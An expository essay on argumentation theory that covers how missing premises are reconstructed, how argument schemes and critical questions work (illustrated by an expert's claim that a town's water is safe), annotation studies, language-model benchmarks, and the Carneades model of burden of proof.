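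People may leave out a premise for innocent reasons, usually because the audience already accepts it, but omission can also protect a weak claim. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) describes research by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues on slogans from a 2006 Italian election campaign. Some slogans only implied that the Left would open the borders or bring in property taxes, and voters mostly let this pass. When pilot versions stated the same claims outright, people immediately resisted them and found them implausible. Reboul's explanation is that readers who work out an unstated claim themselves come to regard it as their own, and so believe it more readily. The Italian case suggests that writing out the missing premise can change how people judge an argument, even before anyone asks a critical question.

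### Whether the gaps have to come first

In 2003 Pinto argued that schemes are of little use for finding missing premises. He worked through one of Walton and Reed's examples and concluded that "we're able to identify applicable schemes only because we've already identified implicit premises". An unstated intermediate conclusion also had to be identified first. If he is right, we can match an argument to a scheme only after reconstructing it, so the scheme can't guide the reconstruction.

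An example shows why this is plausible. Someone says, "Dr Rao says the water is safe, so the school should turn its drinking fountains back on." The conclusion of the expert opinion scheme is that a claim is true, but the conclusion here is that the school should do something. To make the argument fit, the critic has to insert "The water is safe" as an intermediate conclusion. The first half is then an appeal to an expert, and the second half is an argument for an action. Pinto would say that the critic could recognise the two schemes only because she had already supplied the sentence that separates them.

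Godden and Walton concede that a scheme can't identify an argument on its own. The critic has to use the wording, the context and the situation, and perhaps what she knows about the arguer's aims. She may also have to supply something unstated before any scheme fits, but they deny that this is always necessary. The stated premises can be enough to suggest a scheme, which then serves as a model to compare with the text. Godden and Walton call the match an interpretative hypothesis and say that the critic must keep checking it as the analysis goes on.

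In the fountains argument, "Dr Rao says" suggests an argument from expert opinion and "should" suggests an argument for an action, even before anyone supplies a missing sentence. A critic who tries both schemes finds that the first lacks a conclusion and the second a premise, and that "The water is safe" would fill both gaps. This method is circular, because she uses the incomplete argument to choose the schemes and then uses the schemes to complete the argument. The circle does no harm as long as the stated words give some clue to the scheme, just as people can guess a smudged word if some of its letters are legible and then check whether the guess fits the rest.

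So the reply works when the text contains enough clues to count against a wrong guess, but it works less well for short arguments. Pastor and Oostdijk give the example of a speaker who refuses the COVID vaccine because she hopes to have babies one day. The missing premise is plainly that vaccines cause infertility, and most readers will see this without first thinking of a scheme, much as Pinto said. Pastor and Oostdijk classify the argument as one from sign, but it fits the argument from negative consequences at least as well, since the speaker rejects an action because of a bad result. Nothing in the sentence rules out either label.

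The choice of label still affects the rest of the check. A critic who treats the vaccine argument as one from consequences will ask how likely infertility is and what good the vaccine does, while one who treats it as an argument from sign will ask how reliable the sign is and whether something else explains it. The questions about signs hardly make sense here. If a scheme's questions seem irrelevant, that is evidence against the match, so the critic can use them to test her hypothesis when the wording doesn't settle it.

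### How far annotators agree

To test whether matching arguments to schemes is guesswork, researchers give several annotators the same texts and check how often they agree. Many early collections are little help because nobody reported how far the annotators agreed, as Habernal and Gurevych complained in 2016. Their examples include the resources that Feng and Hirst used in 2011 and Walton used in 2012. Annotators also need a way to record that no scheme fits, or they will force arguments into the nearest one. In the study of the Ontario election, more than a third of the arguments fitted none of the 14 schemes on the first list.

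Pastor and Oostdijk studied missing premises in 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. At least three of their five annotators worked on each tweet independently, and validators then reviewed the results. The annotators decided whether a tweet contained an argument with an unstated part, identified that part as a premise or the conclusion, and wrote it out.

Walton's schemes limited what they could supply. In symbols, let P be the stated premises and c the conclusion. If P does not entail c, the annotator adds missing premises, M, and a conditional, R, that follows the pattern of a scheme. The reconstruction is complete when P, M and R together entail c. One tweet about whether vaccines prevent infection includes the words "Birx says it wasn't proven, it was just hope". Pastor and Oostdijk reconstruct it with the scheme for position to know:

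- **Stated premise (P):** Birx says that it was not proven that the vaccine prevents infection and transmission.
- **Missing premise (M):** Birx is in a position to know about vaccines.
- **Conditional from the scheme (R):** If Birx is in a position to know about vaccines and says that this was not proven, then it was not proven.
- **Stated conclusion (c):** It was not proven.

The conditional here is strict, although Walton's schemes allow exceptions. Pastor and Oostdijk make it strict so that they can use ordinary logic to check that no step is missing. They acknowledge that this test alone excludes almost nothing, since anyone can pass it by adding "if the premises, then the conclusion". The stronger constraint is that the conditional must follow a recognisable pattern of argument. The missing statement must also take a side on COVID-19 or immigration, at least two parts of the argument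 must be explicit, and an annotator can normally supply only one unstated proposition beyond common sense.

About two-thirds of the tweets contained no enthymeme of this kind. In the rest, the missing part was a premise in 87.5 per cent of cases and the conclusion in 12.5 per cent. Pastor and Oostdijk measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Excluding a reference set that all five annotators worked on, alpha was 0.516 for whether anything was missing. It fell to 0.453 when annotators also had to agree on whether the missing part was a premise or the conclusion.

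Agreement varied widely around those averages. On the three-way choice, alpha ranged from 0.218 in one batch of tweets to 0.753 in another, under the same guidelines. Pastor and Oostdijk attribute most of the difference to who was annotating, not to the tweets. Three of the annotators agreed well with one another, but agreement was low in batches that included a particular fourth person. This suggests that people can learn to do the task consistently, but also that some groups will develop habits that others don't share, so high agreement within a group doesn't prove that its readings are right.

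The figures also overstate the annotators' agreement, because two people can agree that a premise is missing and then supply different ones. One tweet accuses the authorities of using false data to recommend a COVID vaccine for children, calls this an outrage and says that it is all about "socialist control". One annotator supplied the premise that using false data like this is an outrage that calls for action. Another supplied a much more political premise, that manipulating data and suppressing research serves control and not public health. A third found nothing missing. The first two count as agreeing that something was missing, though a critic would need quite different evidence to answer each premise.

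During training, three annotators worked through four sets of tweets while Pastor and Oostdijk revised the guidelines. In the first set, alpha for whether anything was missing was 0.018, hardly better than chance. From the second set on, the annotators had to break each tweet into premises and a conclusion, and to name a scheme or write out its pattern. Alpha reached 0.454 in the third set, which also came with a narrower definition of the topics, then fell in the fourth. A later review found that one annotator's work had been uneven throughout, with runs of poor annotations, especially towards the end of a set. We can't tell how much of the rise was due to the schemes, because the annotators were gaining practice throughout and began using the schemes at the same time as they began separating premises from conclusions.

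Work without schemes gives a rough comparison. Pastor and Oostdijk report that Boltužić and Šnajder (2016) asked annotators to write premises linking pairs of claims from online debates, and that the annotators' wordings overlapped by only 32 per cent. This figure isn't on the same scale as alpha, and people can word the same premise differently, but it shows how much answers can vary when the only instruction is to fill the gap.

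The annotators' task was harder than an ordinary check in some ways. They saw single tweets without the surrounding conversation, annotated about seven and a half tweets an hour, and found more than two hours a day exhausting. Someone checking a colleague's argument knows the background and can usually ask what the colleague meant. When asking is impossible, it makes sense to write down two or three candidate premises and see whether the argument holds up with any of them.

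### Programs that name the scheme

Feng and Hirst tried to classify arguments by scheme automatically as early as 2011, using the most common schemes in the Araucaria database. Language models can now attempt the task from a written description of the schemes, without special training. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) includes this task among 46 tests of how well language models handle arguments. The models had to give each argument from a collection of online debates one of seven labels: means for goal, goal from means, consequence, source knowledge, source authority, rule or principle, and other.

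For this task they give separate macro-F1 scores for three openly available models, Mistral-22b, Qwen3-32b and Llama-3.3-70b. For each label, macro-F1 combines how often the model was correct when it used the label with how often it used the label when it should have. It then averages over all the labels, and a perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.134 and about 0.33, depending on the model and the style of prompt. The upper figure is calculated from the published average over five tests of argument reasoning.

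The lowest score is weak evidence of Qwen3-32b's ability to recognise schemes, because it came from prompts that told the model to reason step by step with a limit of 300 tokens (word fragments). Across the tests of argument reasoning, the model failed to finish in 78 per cent of cases, and Ajjour and colleagues assigned those cases a random label. All three models are also well behind the best of late 2026. Some labels overlap too. "Source knowledge" and "source authority" closely resemble position to know and expert opinion, and many arguments fit both. The test counts only the collection's label as correct, so some of the recorded mistakes may be defensible readings.

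The same models did far better on another test that involves missing premises. They were given a reason, a claim and two candidate warrants, and had to choose the warrant that explains why the claim follows from the reason. Llama-3.3-70b scored 0.908 when its prompt included a few solved examples, compared with 0.257 for naming the scheme under the same conditions. Guessing would get about half the warrants right, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it is still large. In the case of the vaccine and the babies, too, the missing premise is obvious and the name of the scheme is not. A critic who can't decide on a scheme may still have a good idea of what the argument assumes.

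A program has to detect that a premise is missing before it can supply one. Pastor and Oostdijk trained a small language model to identify tweets containing enthymemes and tested it on 149 tweets it had not seen. When trained on the annotators' majority verdicts, it found 60.8 per cent of the enthymemes. When trained instead on estimated probabilities, which treated tweets the annotators disagreed about as doubtful cases, it found 70.6 per cent. The second version's overall accuracy was 68.9 per cent, not much better than answering "no enthymeme" every time. Pastor and Oostdijk also changed another part of the training between the two versions and regard the result as preliminary, but it suggests that the annotators' disagreements contained information and were not just mistakes.

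### Testing a supplied premise by logic

In 2002, *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* described finding an algorithm to supply the right missing statements as extremely difficult. A language model can now produce plausible candidates immediately, but they still have to be checked. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, Feng and Hunter (2026) built a system that checks such candidates with formal logic, though it does not use Walton's schemes.

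1. A language model receives the stated premise and the claim, and writes one, two or three short statements that lead from one to the other.
2. A parser turns every sentence into a graph of who did what to whom, and another program turns the graphs into logical formulas.
3. A further model compares the parts of the formulas. It treats parts with similar meanings as the same, so that "a tiger is walking" can support "a tiger is moving", and it marks pairs that conflict, such as walking and sleeping.
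4. A solver tests whether the premises could all be true while the claim is false. If they couldn't, the claim follows.

Feng and Hunter tested the system on two collections. ARCT contains arguments from debates, each with a correct and an incorrect candidate for the missing premise. ANLI contains pairs of events from very short stories, with candidate explanations of how one led to the other. In one pair, Jane teaches the piano but spends the morning drinking coffee and reading, and the explanation is that none of her students had a lesson that day. The table gives the share of 250 items in each collection for which the solver correctly found that the claim followed.

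| Premise supplied | ANLI (stories) | ARCT (debates) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The collection's own correct premise | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One statement from the language model | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two statements | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three statements | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The top row of the table suggests that the solver accepts claims too easily. These arguments and stories are incomplete, so hardly any of the claims should follow before someone supplies the missing part, but the solver counted almost half of the ANLI claims as proved. The likely reason is the loose matching in the third step. The formulas consist of small statements joined by "and" and "not", so in simple cases a claim counts as proved once each part of it resembles some part of the premises. This may also explain why longer chains do better than the premises that came with the collections. The language model was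 shown the claim, and each statement it adds is another chance to match the claim's wording.

Feng and Hunter also had the language model write unhelpful chains, which lead away from the claim, to see whether the system would reject them. With three statements, the system recognised unhelpful chains better than helpful ones on the debates (F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.58), so it doesn't simply accept everything. But it only judged candidates it was given, and the experiment didn't test whether a premise was true or whether the person who made the argument would have accepted it.

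Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs*, then tested the system on a harder collection, 112 short argumentative texts that experts had divided into claims and premises. They took 420 pairs of statements from these texts, and the system had to decide whether one statement supported the other, attacked it or was unrelated to it. Each relation made up a third of the pairs, so random guessing would get about 33 per cent. The system's accuracy was about 43 per cent with no supplied premises, 51 per cent with one and 55.5 per cent with a chain of four, and it fell slightly with longer chains.

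These results are weaker evidence than they seem that the system can analyse an unfamiliar argument. The language model was given a label for whether each premise supported or attacked the claim, and wrote its chain to fit. It wrote no chains for unrelated pairs. Feng and Hunter wanted to explain relations that had already been identified, so the labels suited their purpose. But a critic who doesn't yet know whether a premise supports a conclusion could not supply that label.

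One of their examples shows that added premises can make an argument logically complete without reflecting what the writer meant. A writer argues that landfills are a bad way to handle rubbish because they produce a lot of odour. Asked for one missing premise, the language model wrote that odour is a negative environmental impact, which the writer would surely accept. Asked for a chain of premises, it wrote that odour indicates poor decomposition, that decomposition releases harmful gases, that the gases pollute the surrounding air, and that air pollution harms human health. Chains like this raised the system's accuracy, but if a critic showed that the gases are harmless, the writer could fairly reply that she had only complained about the smell.

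## What each critical question tests

Once the critic has chosen a scheme and written out the missing premises, she can ask the scheme's critical questions. These questions test different things, though Walton's numbered lists don't show this. If Dr Rao is not a toxicologist, a premise of the argument about the water is false. The argument also fails if Dr Rao is a liar, even though both premises can still be true.

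### Four roles for a question

Verheij (2002), in *Dialectical Argumentation with Argumentation Schemes*, used formal logic to study Walton's schemes and found that critical questions play four roles. In the table, P stands for an argument's combined premises and c for its conclusion. The scheme is the rule "if P, then c", which allows exceptions. The logical forms are based on Walton and Gordon's (2005) description of Verheij's system in *Critical Questions in Computational Models of Legal Argument*.

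| Role | What the critic asks | Logical form |
|---|---|---|
| Doubting a premise | Is this premise true, or well supported? | Without P, the rule "if P, then c" gives no reason for c. |
| Pointing to an exception | Is this a case in which the scheme fails? | If the exception holds, then not (if P, then c). |
| Setting a condition | Does something hold that the scheme needs? | If the condition holds, then (if P, then c). |
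| Pointing to a counterargument | Do other arguments bear on the conclusion? | If certain other premises hold, then not c. |

Verheij illustrates exceptions and conditions with a rule of criminal law that a court can imprison someone for up to n years if that person has committed a crime that carries up to n years in prison. Force majeure, an overwhelming event that justified the act, is an exception to the rule. One condition for applying it is that the accused has come before a qualified criminal judge. An exception is the basis for an undercutter, while a counterargument against the conclusion is a rebuttal.

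Walton and Gordon point out that a condition in Verheij's system is logically equivalent to an extra premise: "if the condition and P hold, then c". So whether something is a premise or a condition can depend on how the scheme's author phrased it.

A critic can doubt the premises of any argument and look for counterarguments to any conclusion. Exceptions and conditions depend on the type of argument, so a list of questions written for a particular scheme helps most with these.

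The four roles don't cover everything on Walton's lists. His basic scheme for a personal attack goes from "a is a bad person" to "a's argument should not be accepted". One of its critical questions tests the premise. Another, whether a's badness is relevant to a's argument, sets a condition. But a further question is whether the attacker wants people to reject the argument outright or only to give it less weight. This concerns what the conclusion is rather than whether it follows. *Preciseness is a virtue* (Hoppmann, 2013) reports that Hansen has a separate category for questions about the nature of the conclusion. His other categories cover whether the premises are acceptable, whether they are sufficient, whether anything defeats the argument, and any remaining questions.

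### Which questions are legitimate

Verheij's roles describe which part of an argument a question attacks, while Godden and Walton explain why a question belongs on the list. They hold that every legitimate critical question tests part of the argument's cogency, meaning whether its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, or sufficient for it. Some logicians also require that nobody knows of better reasons for the opposite conclusion. Godden and Walton treat this as part of sufficiency, so both undercutters and rebuttals count against it.

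The two accounts are fairly compatible. Questions that doubt a premise test acceptability, while those that point to exceptions or counterarguments test sufficiency. Questions about conditions can test sufficiency or relevance, as in asking whether a's badness is relevant. The cogency standard also gives a reason to exclude some questions. Whether Dr Rao has a pleasant manner is not a critical question, because neither answer affects how well the premises support the conclusion.

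Godden and Walton agree that any argument whose premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient is a good one. A critic could therefore test for cogency directly, but they defend critical questions on practical grounds. Arguments of one type tend to go wrong in the same few ways, and critics can use the questions to check for those faults. A householder who wonders whether Dr Rao's word is "sufficient" may not know where to look, but she can easily find out whether Dr Rao tested the water.

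### The six questions put to Dr Rao

Verheij's roles apply to Walton's six questions for expert opinion as follows, though Verheij did not sort these questions himself. The third column gives Godden and Walton's classification.

| Question | Role | Part of cogency | What a bad answer exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Expertise | Premise and condition | Sufficiency | A premise that is false, or true but too weak |
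| 2. Field | Premise | Acceptability | A false premise, often an unstated one |
| 3. Opinion | Premise | Acceptability | A false premise or a missing step |
| 4. Trustworthiness | Exception | Sufficiency | An unjustified step |
| 5. Consistency | Counterargument and exception | Sufficiency | An unjustified step, and perhaps a false conclusion |
| 6. Backup evidence | Condition | Sufficiency | An unjustified step |

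**Expertise.** If Dr Rao has assessed drinking water for twenty years, the argument stands. If Dr Rao's only training is a weekend course, the premise that Dr Rao is an expert is false and the argument fails. The case is harder to judge if Dr Rao earned a doctorate in toxicology thirty years ago and has sold houses ever since. Dr Rao may still count as a toxicologist, but that is now a poor reason to drink the water. The question can expose either a false premise or weak support for the conclusion, which may be why theorists classify it differently. Walton and Gordon say it challenges the premise that the source has expert knowledge, whereas Godden and Walton say it tests how strongly the premises support the conclusion.

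**Field.** This question tests the speaker's unstated premise about toxicology. If people are worried about a factory's solvent spill in the river, toxicology is the right field and the argument holds. If they are worried about a burst sewer, the main danger is bacteria, and Dr Rao has the wrong expertise. Godden and Walton add that the classification depends on how the scheme is worded. Some versions state that the source is an expert without naming a field. That premise is true even when the expert's field is wrong, so the problem is its relevance.

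**Opinion.** The argument passes if Dr Rao's report states that the water is fit for anyone to drink, and fails if Dr Rao never commented on the water. But the speaker may have turned a similar statement, such as "We found no lead above the legal limit", into "safe to drink". Walton and Gordon note that the scheme's minor premise requires the expert to have asserted A itself, while the critical question is about an assertion that implies A. The question therefore also checks the step from what the expert said to what the speaker reports, and the remark about lead doesn't support that step.

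**Trustworthiness.** The argument passes this question if Dr Rao has no ties to the water company and has criticised it in earlier reports. It fails if Dr Rao hid another town's bad results last year. Godden and Walton mention bias under expertise, while Walton and Gordon put objectivity under trustworthiness. A critic who learns that the water company pays Dr Rao could raise this under either heading, as long as she counts it only once.

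**Consistency.** The argument survives if the county laboratory and a university team have examined the same supply and agree with Dr Rao. If both found the water unsafe, the argument fails in two ways, as Godden and Walton explain. The disagreement is a reason to doubt Dr Rao's reliability, and the other experts' findings are evidence for the opposite conclusion. However, the usual wording of the question also allows a "yes" when no other expert has examined the water, since none has contradicted Dr Rao. The critic should ask whether anyone else has examined it before she takes "yes" as support.

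**Backup evidence.** Godden and Walton say that this question distinguishes an expert who has looked into the matter from one who is only giving an opinion. The argument holds up if Dr Rao tested recent samples from taps all over town, but not if Dr Rao told a reporter over the phone, from general knowledge, that water in the region is usually fine. Even a householder who can't interpret test results can find out whether there are any and how old they are.

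The questions about expertise, field and opinion are thus the main ones for finding false or missing premises, and the other three for finding an unjustified step. This distinction affects how the speaker can repair the argument. If Dr Rao is in the wrong field, the speaker can look for a microbiologist who says the same thing. If Dr Rao was guessing, it doesn't help to repeat that Dr Rao is a toxicologist, because nobody denied that.

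Most bad answers to the critical questions leave the householder with about as much reason to think the water is safe as she had before anyone mentioned Dr Rao. Only contrary findings by other experts, or evidence that Dr Rao hid bad results from this town, suggest that the water is dangerous.

### Questions that repeat a premise

Verheij argues that there is no need to list questions that only doubt a stated premise. A scheme with n premises automatically has n such questions ("Is premise 1 true?" and so on), because every scheme depends on its premises being true or well supported. Walton and Gordon apply this to the scheme for expert opinion and find its first three questions arguably redundant. *Diagramming, Argumentation Schemes And Critical Questions* had already acknowledged that some questions in Walton's 1996 lists seemed just to repeat a premise, and that Hastings's lists had the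 same problem, perhaps even more obviously.

Walton and Gordon accept Verheij's proposal to leave out questions that repeat a scheme's premises in formal models, where a general rule can require a check of every premise. They explain that the original lists include these questions because critical questions mix facts about when a scheme works with advice on how to criticise an argument. The repeated questions remind the user to check the premises.

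Such a reminder is useful in a dialogue, where people let premises pass without noticing them. A question can also make the proponent reconsider. Godden and Walton describe a mild way of asking that probes an argument without objecting to it. They point out that even a mild question about alternatives to a plan can undermine the argument for it, if the proponent realises she overlooked some. Similarly, a speaker asked "Is Dr Rao a toxicologist?" may remember that Dr Rao is a dentist.

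Verheij's point is also weaker when the speaker has left the premise out. The scheme contains a premise about Dr Rao's field but the speaker's argument does not, and a listener may notice the premise only by asking the question. It makes sense to drop the repeated questions from a formal model and keep them on a checklist for people.

### What counts as a critical question

Hoppmann found that theorists mean different things by "critical question". The pragma-dialectical school ties the questions closely to its schemes, but also includes questions about whether a premise is true. Walton's questions also belong to schemes, but he recognised that a critic may have to look beyond a single argument. Other writers discuss many of the same ideas under names such as "objection" and "undercutting defeater". Hoppmann complains that the theory has advanced while practising critics still have to rely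 on rough checklists that often conflict.

He points out that "critical questions" could mean questions useful for criticism, or questions that test what is critical to an argument's success. He chooses the second meaning and sorts the questions into three levels by what they test.

- **A single argument.** Some questions apply to every argument, such as whether the stated premises are correct. Others depend on the scheme. For an authority, Hoppmann asks whether the source's past statements have been reliable, and whether the source is speaking under similar conditions now, for example without bias. If the answer is bad, the speaker must find another argument or drop the point.
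- **The whole case.** The critic asks whether the speaker has said enough to overcome existing presumptions against her claim and any relevant counterarguments. If not, the speaker needs more arguments.
- **The discussion.** The critic asks whether people could speak without fear, had time to prepare and had access to the relevant information. If not, they should double-check whatever they accepted, even though it may be right.

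Suppose the council published Dr Rao's results five minutes before a public meeting, and nobody there objected. The silence would be only weak evidence that the argument is sound, but asking the six questions for expert opinion would not reveal this. Asking Hoppmann's third-level questions would, but counting them as critical questions makes the definition very broad, because questions about how people run a meeting have nothing to do with schemes. He admits that what to call a critical question is ultimately an arbitrary choice. His levels are still useful because each calls for a different response.

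In *Questions, Arguments, and Natural Language Semantics*, Wyner argues that on his formal account critical questions do not attack arguments, as theorists often say they do, though answers to them might. "Did Dr Rao test the water?" can be answered yes or no, and only "no" counts against the argument. Whether the argument should lose its force while the question is unanswered depends on the burden of proof.

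### Turning questions into premises

In *Some Critical Questions about Critical Questions*, Becker suggests that every critical question is either an implicit premise or a general rule that applies well beyond the scheme. For example, the question "Is Dr Rao's assertion based on evidence?" becomes the premise "Dr Rao's assertion is based on evidence." Becker would write out all such premises and qualify the conclusion with a word such as "presumably", so that the argument becomes deductively valid. The critic would then only have to check the premises.

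One premise he adds is that the conclusion is reliable enough to act on. In an example he takes from Toulmin, the evidence of somebody's nationality is good enough for choosing a topic of small talk but not for issuing a passport. Similarly, Dr Rao's word might be enough for someone filling a kettle but not for a hospital that needs water for dialysis. Walton's six questions don't cover what is at stake, so this premise adds something to them.

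Becker's general rules include "Check the premises!", which applies to any argument, and "Clarify vague expressions!", which applies to any conversation. "Check the reliability of information sources!" applies to any rational action, such as choosing a dictionary. He thinks removing critical questions that merely repeat such rules would leave people with less to memorise.

His sorting of the expert-opinion questions is not always convincing. He puts the question about backup evidence under the rule about vague expressions, but a householder who asks whether Dr Rao tested the water isn't asking what a word means. He also gives "How credible is the expert?" as an example of a question specific to one scheme, but later treats it as a general rule about sources. It could be classified either way, since it applies a general rule to a particular kind of source.

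Walton and Gordon convert fewer questions into premises. They say that someone who appeals to an expert assumes that the expert is credible, is in the right field, said something that supports the claim and had evidence for it. They do not count trustworthiness and agreement with other experts as implicit premises, because a critic who challenges either has to produce evidence. But someone who relies on Dr Rao surely also assumes that Dr Rao isn't lying. The two groups of questions seem to differ in who must supply the evidence, as Walton and Gordon suggest, and not in what the speaker assumes.

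Becker still recommended critical questions for live debate, where his full reconstruction would be too slow. Hernández goes further in *Disentangling Critical Questions from Argument Schemes* (2023), arguing that tying the questions to schemes has harmed research on schemes.

### Yes or no, or how much

Hoppmann words his questions so that "yes" always favours the argument. For an analogy, he asks whether the two cases are essentially similar, not whether they differ significantly. In Schellens's 1985 list, which Hoppmann discusses, "yes" favours the argument on some questions and weakens it on others. Walton's lists are mixed too. "Yes" favours the argument when the question is whether Dr Rao's assertion is based on evidence, but weakens it when the question is whether other events would account for a sign more reliably. Wording every question so that "yes" favours the argument makes a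 checklist quicker to use and mistakes less likely.

A different proposal is to avoid yes-or-no questions altogether. Each question would be open, belong to one premise and have an answer that comes in degrees. The premises would raise the relevant considerations, and the questions would only examine them. Walton's usual list does both jobs at once, since the scheme has two premises but the questions bring in honesty, other experts and evidence for the first time. For Dr Rao, the open version might look like this:

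| Premise | Open question |
|---|---|
| Dr Rao is an expert in toxicology. | How good a toxicologist is Dr Rao? |
| The safety of the water is a matter for toxicology. | How many of the likely dangers does toxicology cover? |
| Dr Rao says that the water is safe to drink. | How closely do Dr Rao's words match this claim? |
| Dr Rao is honest. | How far can people rely on Dr Rao to report findings truthfully? |
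| Other experts agree. | How many experts have examined the water, and how far do they agree? |
| Dr Rao's opinion is based on evidence. | How good is the evidence, and how recent? |

The open wording helps most when neither a plain yes nor a plain no would be accurate. Suppose Dr Rao tested three taps, all in the new part of town. The householder can answer "yes" to "Is the assertion based on evidence?" and may move on, whereas "How good is the evidence?" prompts her to ask about the old pipes. The open wording also closes the gap in the question about other experts, because she has to find out how many have looked into the matter.

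The open version also has drawbacks. It requires six premises, and the person who cited Dr Rao may never have thought about some of them. The critic also has to combine answers that come in degrees somehow, whereas a clear "no" to "Did Dr Rao say this?" settles the matter. A critic in a hurry could begin with yes-or-no questions and use the open ones where a "yes" would leave out too much.

### Different questions for different authorities

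All these proposals assume that Dr Rao's authority comes from knowledge. *A new typology for arguments from authority* (Zenker and Yu, 2020) distinguishes four sources of authority: knowledge, power, attractiveness and majority. An authority of each kind can either assert that something is true or direct people to do something, which gives eight sub-schemes.

The town's water supply could be the subject of all four kinds of appeal. A toxicologist has authority from knowledge, while a health officer who can order people to boil their water has authority from power. A popular actor who praises the water in an advertisement relies on attractiveness, and someone who points out that nearly everybody in town drinks it appeals to a majority.

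Residents who want to know whether they must obey the health officer should ask whether the post carries the power to issue such an order, whether the order covers their street and whether it is still in force. The officer's knowledge of toxicology has little bearing on these questions, though it matters a great deal in judging whether the water is dangerous. Araszkiewicz and Koszowy discuss this kind of authority, such as an officer's order to soldiers or a judge's decision. They note that people often see a relation of authority as a sufficient reason to act, although it sometimes deserves scrutiny.

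*Two Kinds Of Arguments From Authority In The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy (2014)* gives administrative authority its own scheme and critical questions. It also explores the hypothesis that confusing this kind of authority with expertise best explains how fallacious appeals to authority work. A mayor who announces that the water is safe may sound like an expert because people respect the office. Asking the field question would expose the mistake, but people used to following the mayor's instructions may not think to ask it.

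Zenker and Yu (2022) worked out critical questions for one of the eight sub-schemes, in which someone with authority from knowledge asserts that a claim is true. They adapted questions about arguments in general to this type and showed how the same method could improve the questions for other schemes.

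## Who has to answer: critical questions and the burden of proof

Suppose a neighbour tells a householder that the water is safe because Dr Rao said so. The householder asks whether Dr Rao tested it before saying so, and the neighbour doesn't know. Perhaps the neighbour must now find out, and the householder need not accept the claim until then. Or perhaps the householder must give some evidence that there were no tests before her doubt counts.

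Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007) name these two positions in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*. On the shifting burden theory, merely asking a critical question makes the argument default, and only an appropriate answer restores it. On the backup evidence theory, the question has no such effect until the person asking it supports it with evidence.

The shifting burden theory came first, and Walton held it in his 1996 book. People who only ask a question assert nothing, so they seemed to have nothing to defend. Walton and Godden (2005) explain in *The Nature and Status of Critical Questions in Argumentation Schemes* that doubts arose when researchers tried to draw critical questions on argument diagrams. In 2001, Chris Reed asked whether the questions could appear there as implicit premises. The questions about an expert's trustworthiness and agreement with other experts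 did not fit, because they seemed to need evidence from the questioner.

Neither theory works for every question. If the shifting burden theory did, arguments would be too easy to stop. Anyone who disliked a conclusion could suspend any appeal to an expert by asking a question like "Is Dr Rao honest?", because the neighbour can hardly prove that Dr Rao has never lied. Applying the backup evidence theory to every question would make arguments too hard to stop, since Dr Rao's guess would count as expert opinion until somebody proved that it was a guess.

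Walton and Godden add that the burden of proof depends partly on how the respondent asks a question. If he mildly asks whether there are alternatives to a plan, the proponent can restore her argument by replying that she can't think of any, and the respondent must then name one. If he asks rhetorically, implying that there is a better plan, he has made a claim and must support it. In both cases, they hold that the respondent must show that an answer is unsatisfactory.

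This rule prevents endless obstruction, but it may require too little of the proponent. The neighbour could say "I'm sure there were tests", and the householder would then need evidence that there weren't, just as under the backup evidence theory. So it matters how good an answer has to be, as well as who has to give it.

### Three kinds of premise

The Carneades model, named after an ancient Greek sceptic who stressed plausible reasoning, is a set of mathematical definitions that its designers also turned into a computer program. It represents critical questions as extra premises and divides premises into three kinds according to who must supply evidence.

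A contract dispute shows why the kinds differ. A plaintiff says that he and the defendant have a contract, because he made an offer and the defendant accepted it. Under Dutch civil law, the plaintiff must support such claims with evidence, even if the defendant stays silent. If he then produces witnesses and the defendant still says nothing, the court must accept his claims. The defendant's silence therefore counts as consent only after the plaintiff has produced evidence.

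Gordon and colleagues define the three kinds as follows:

- **Ordinary premises** need support from the start, and the proponent must supply it.
- **Assumptions** hold until somebody questions them. The proponent must then support them.
- **Exceptions** are circumstances that would defeat the argument. The respondent must supply evidence that they obtain.

The model also keeps track of the status of each statement. A statement is *stated* once someone has used it in an argument, and *questioned* once someone has made an issue of it. It becomes *accepted* or *rejected* when someone with the authority to do so, such as a judge, or the parties themselves, decides the matter. Whether a premise holds depends on its kind and its status:

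| Status of the statement | Ordinary premise | Assumption | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Holds if the statement is acceptable | Holds | Holds if the statement is not acceptable |
| Questioned | Holds if the statement is acceptable | Holds if the statement is acceptable | Holds if the statement is not acceptable |
| Accepted | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Rejected | Fails | Fails | Holds |

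Here, a statement is accepted when somebody has decided to accept it, and acceptable when the arguments for it are good enough so far. In the column for exceptions, "Dr Rao is unreliable" is an exception to the argument about the water. It holds as a premise when nobody has shown that Dr Rao is unreliable.

The model treats assumptions and ordinary premises differently only until someone questions them (the first row). Until then, an assumption holds without support, but an ordinary premise needs it.

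### Three proof standards

An argument is *defensible* if all its premises hold. A statement is acceptable if the defensible arguments for and against it satisfy its proof standard. Gordon and colleagues define three standards, from the weakest to the strictest:

- **Scintilla of evidence:** there is at least one defensible argument for the statement.
- **Best argument:** some defensible argument for the statement has priority over every defensible argument against it.
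- **Dialectical validity:** there is at least one defensible argument for the statement and none against it.

Suppose Dr Rao's word gives a defensible argument that the water is safe, and a laboratory report of dangerous lead levels gives a defensible argument that it is not. "The water is safe" and its denial then both meet the scintilla standard. The first meets the best argument standard only if someone has ranked Dr Rao's word above the laboratory report, and it fails dialectical validity whatever the ranking. Gordon and colleagues prove that under the two stricter standards a statement and its denial cannot both be acceptable.

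These definitions refer to one another, because whether a premise holds can depend on whether a statement is acceptable, which depends on other arguments and their premises. The calculation still ends, because the model bans circular chains of argument. Every chain therefore leads back to statements that nobody has argued for, and these fail all three standards.

### The argument about the water, move by move

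Gordon and colleagues adapt the scheme for expert opinion to the model. They make the questions about field and opinion part of the two ordinary premises and treat the other four questions as assumptions or exceptions.

| Kind | Recast scheme | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise | E is an expert in the subject domain S containing the proposition A. | Dr Rao is an expert in toxicology, which covers the safety of the water. |
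| Ordinary premise | E asserts A. | Dr Rao says that the water is safe. |
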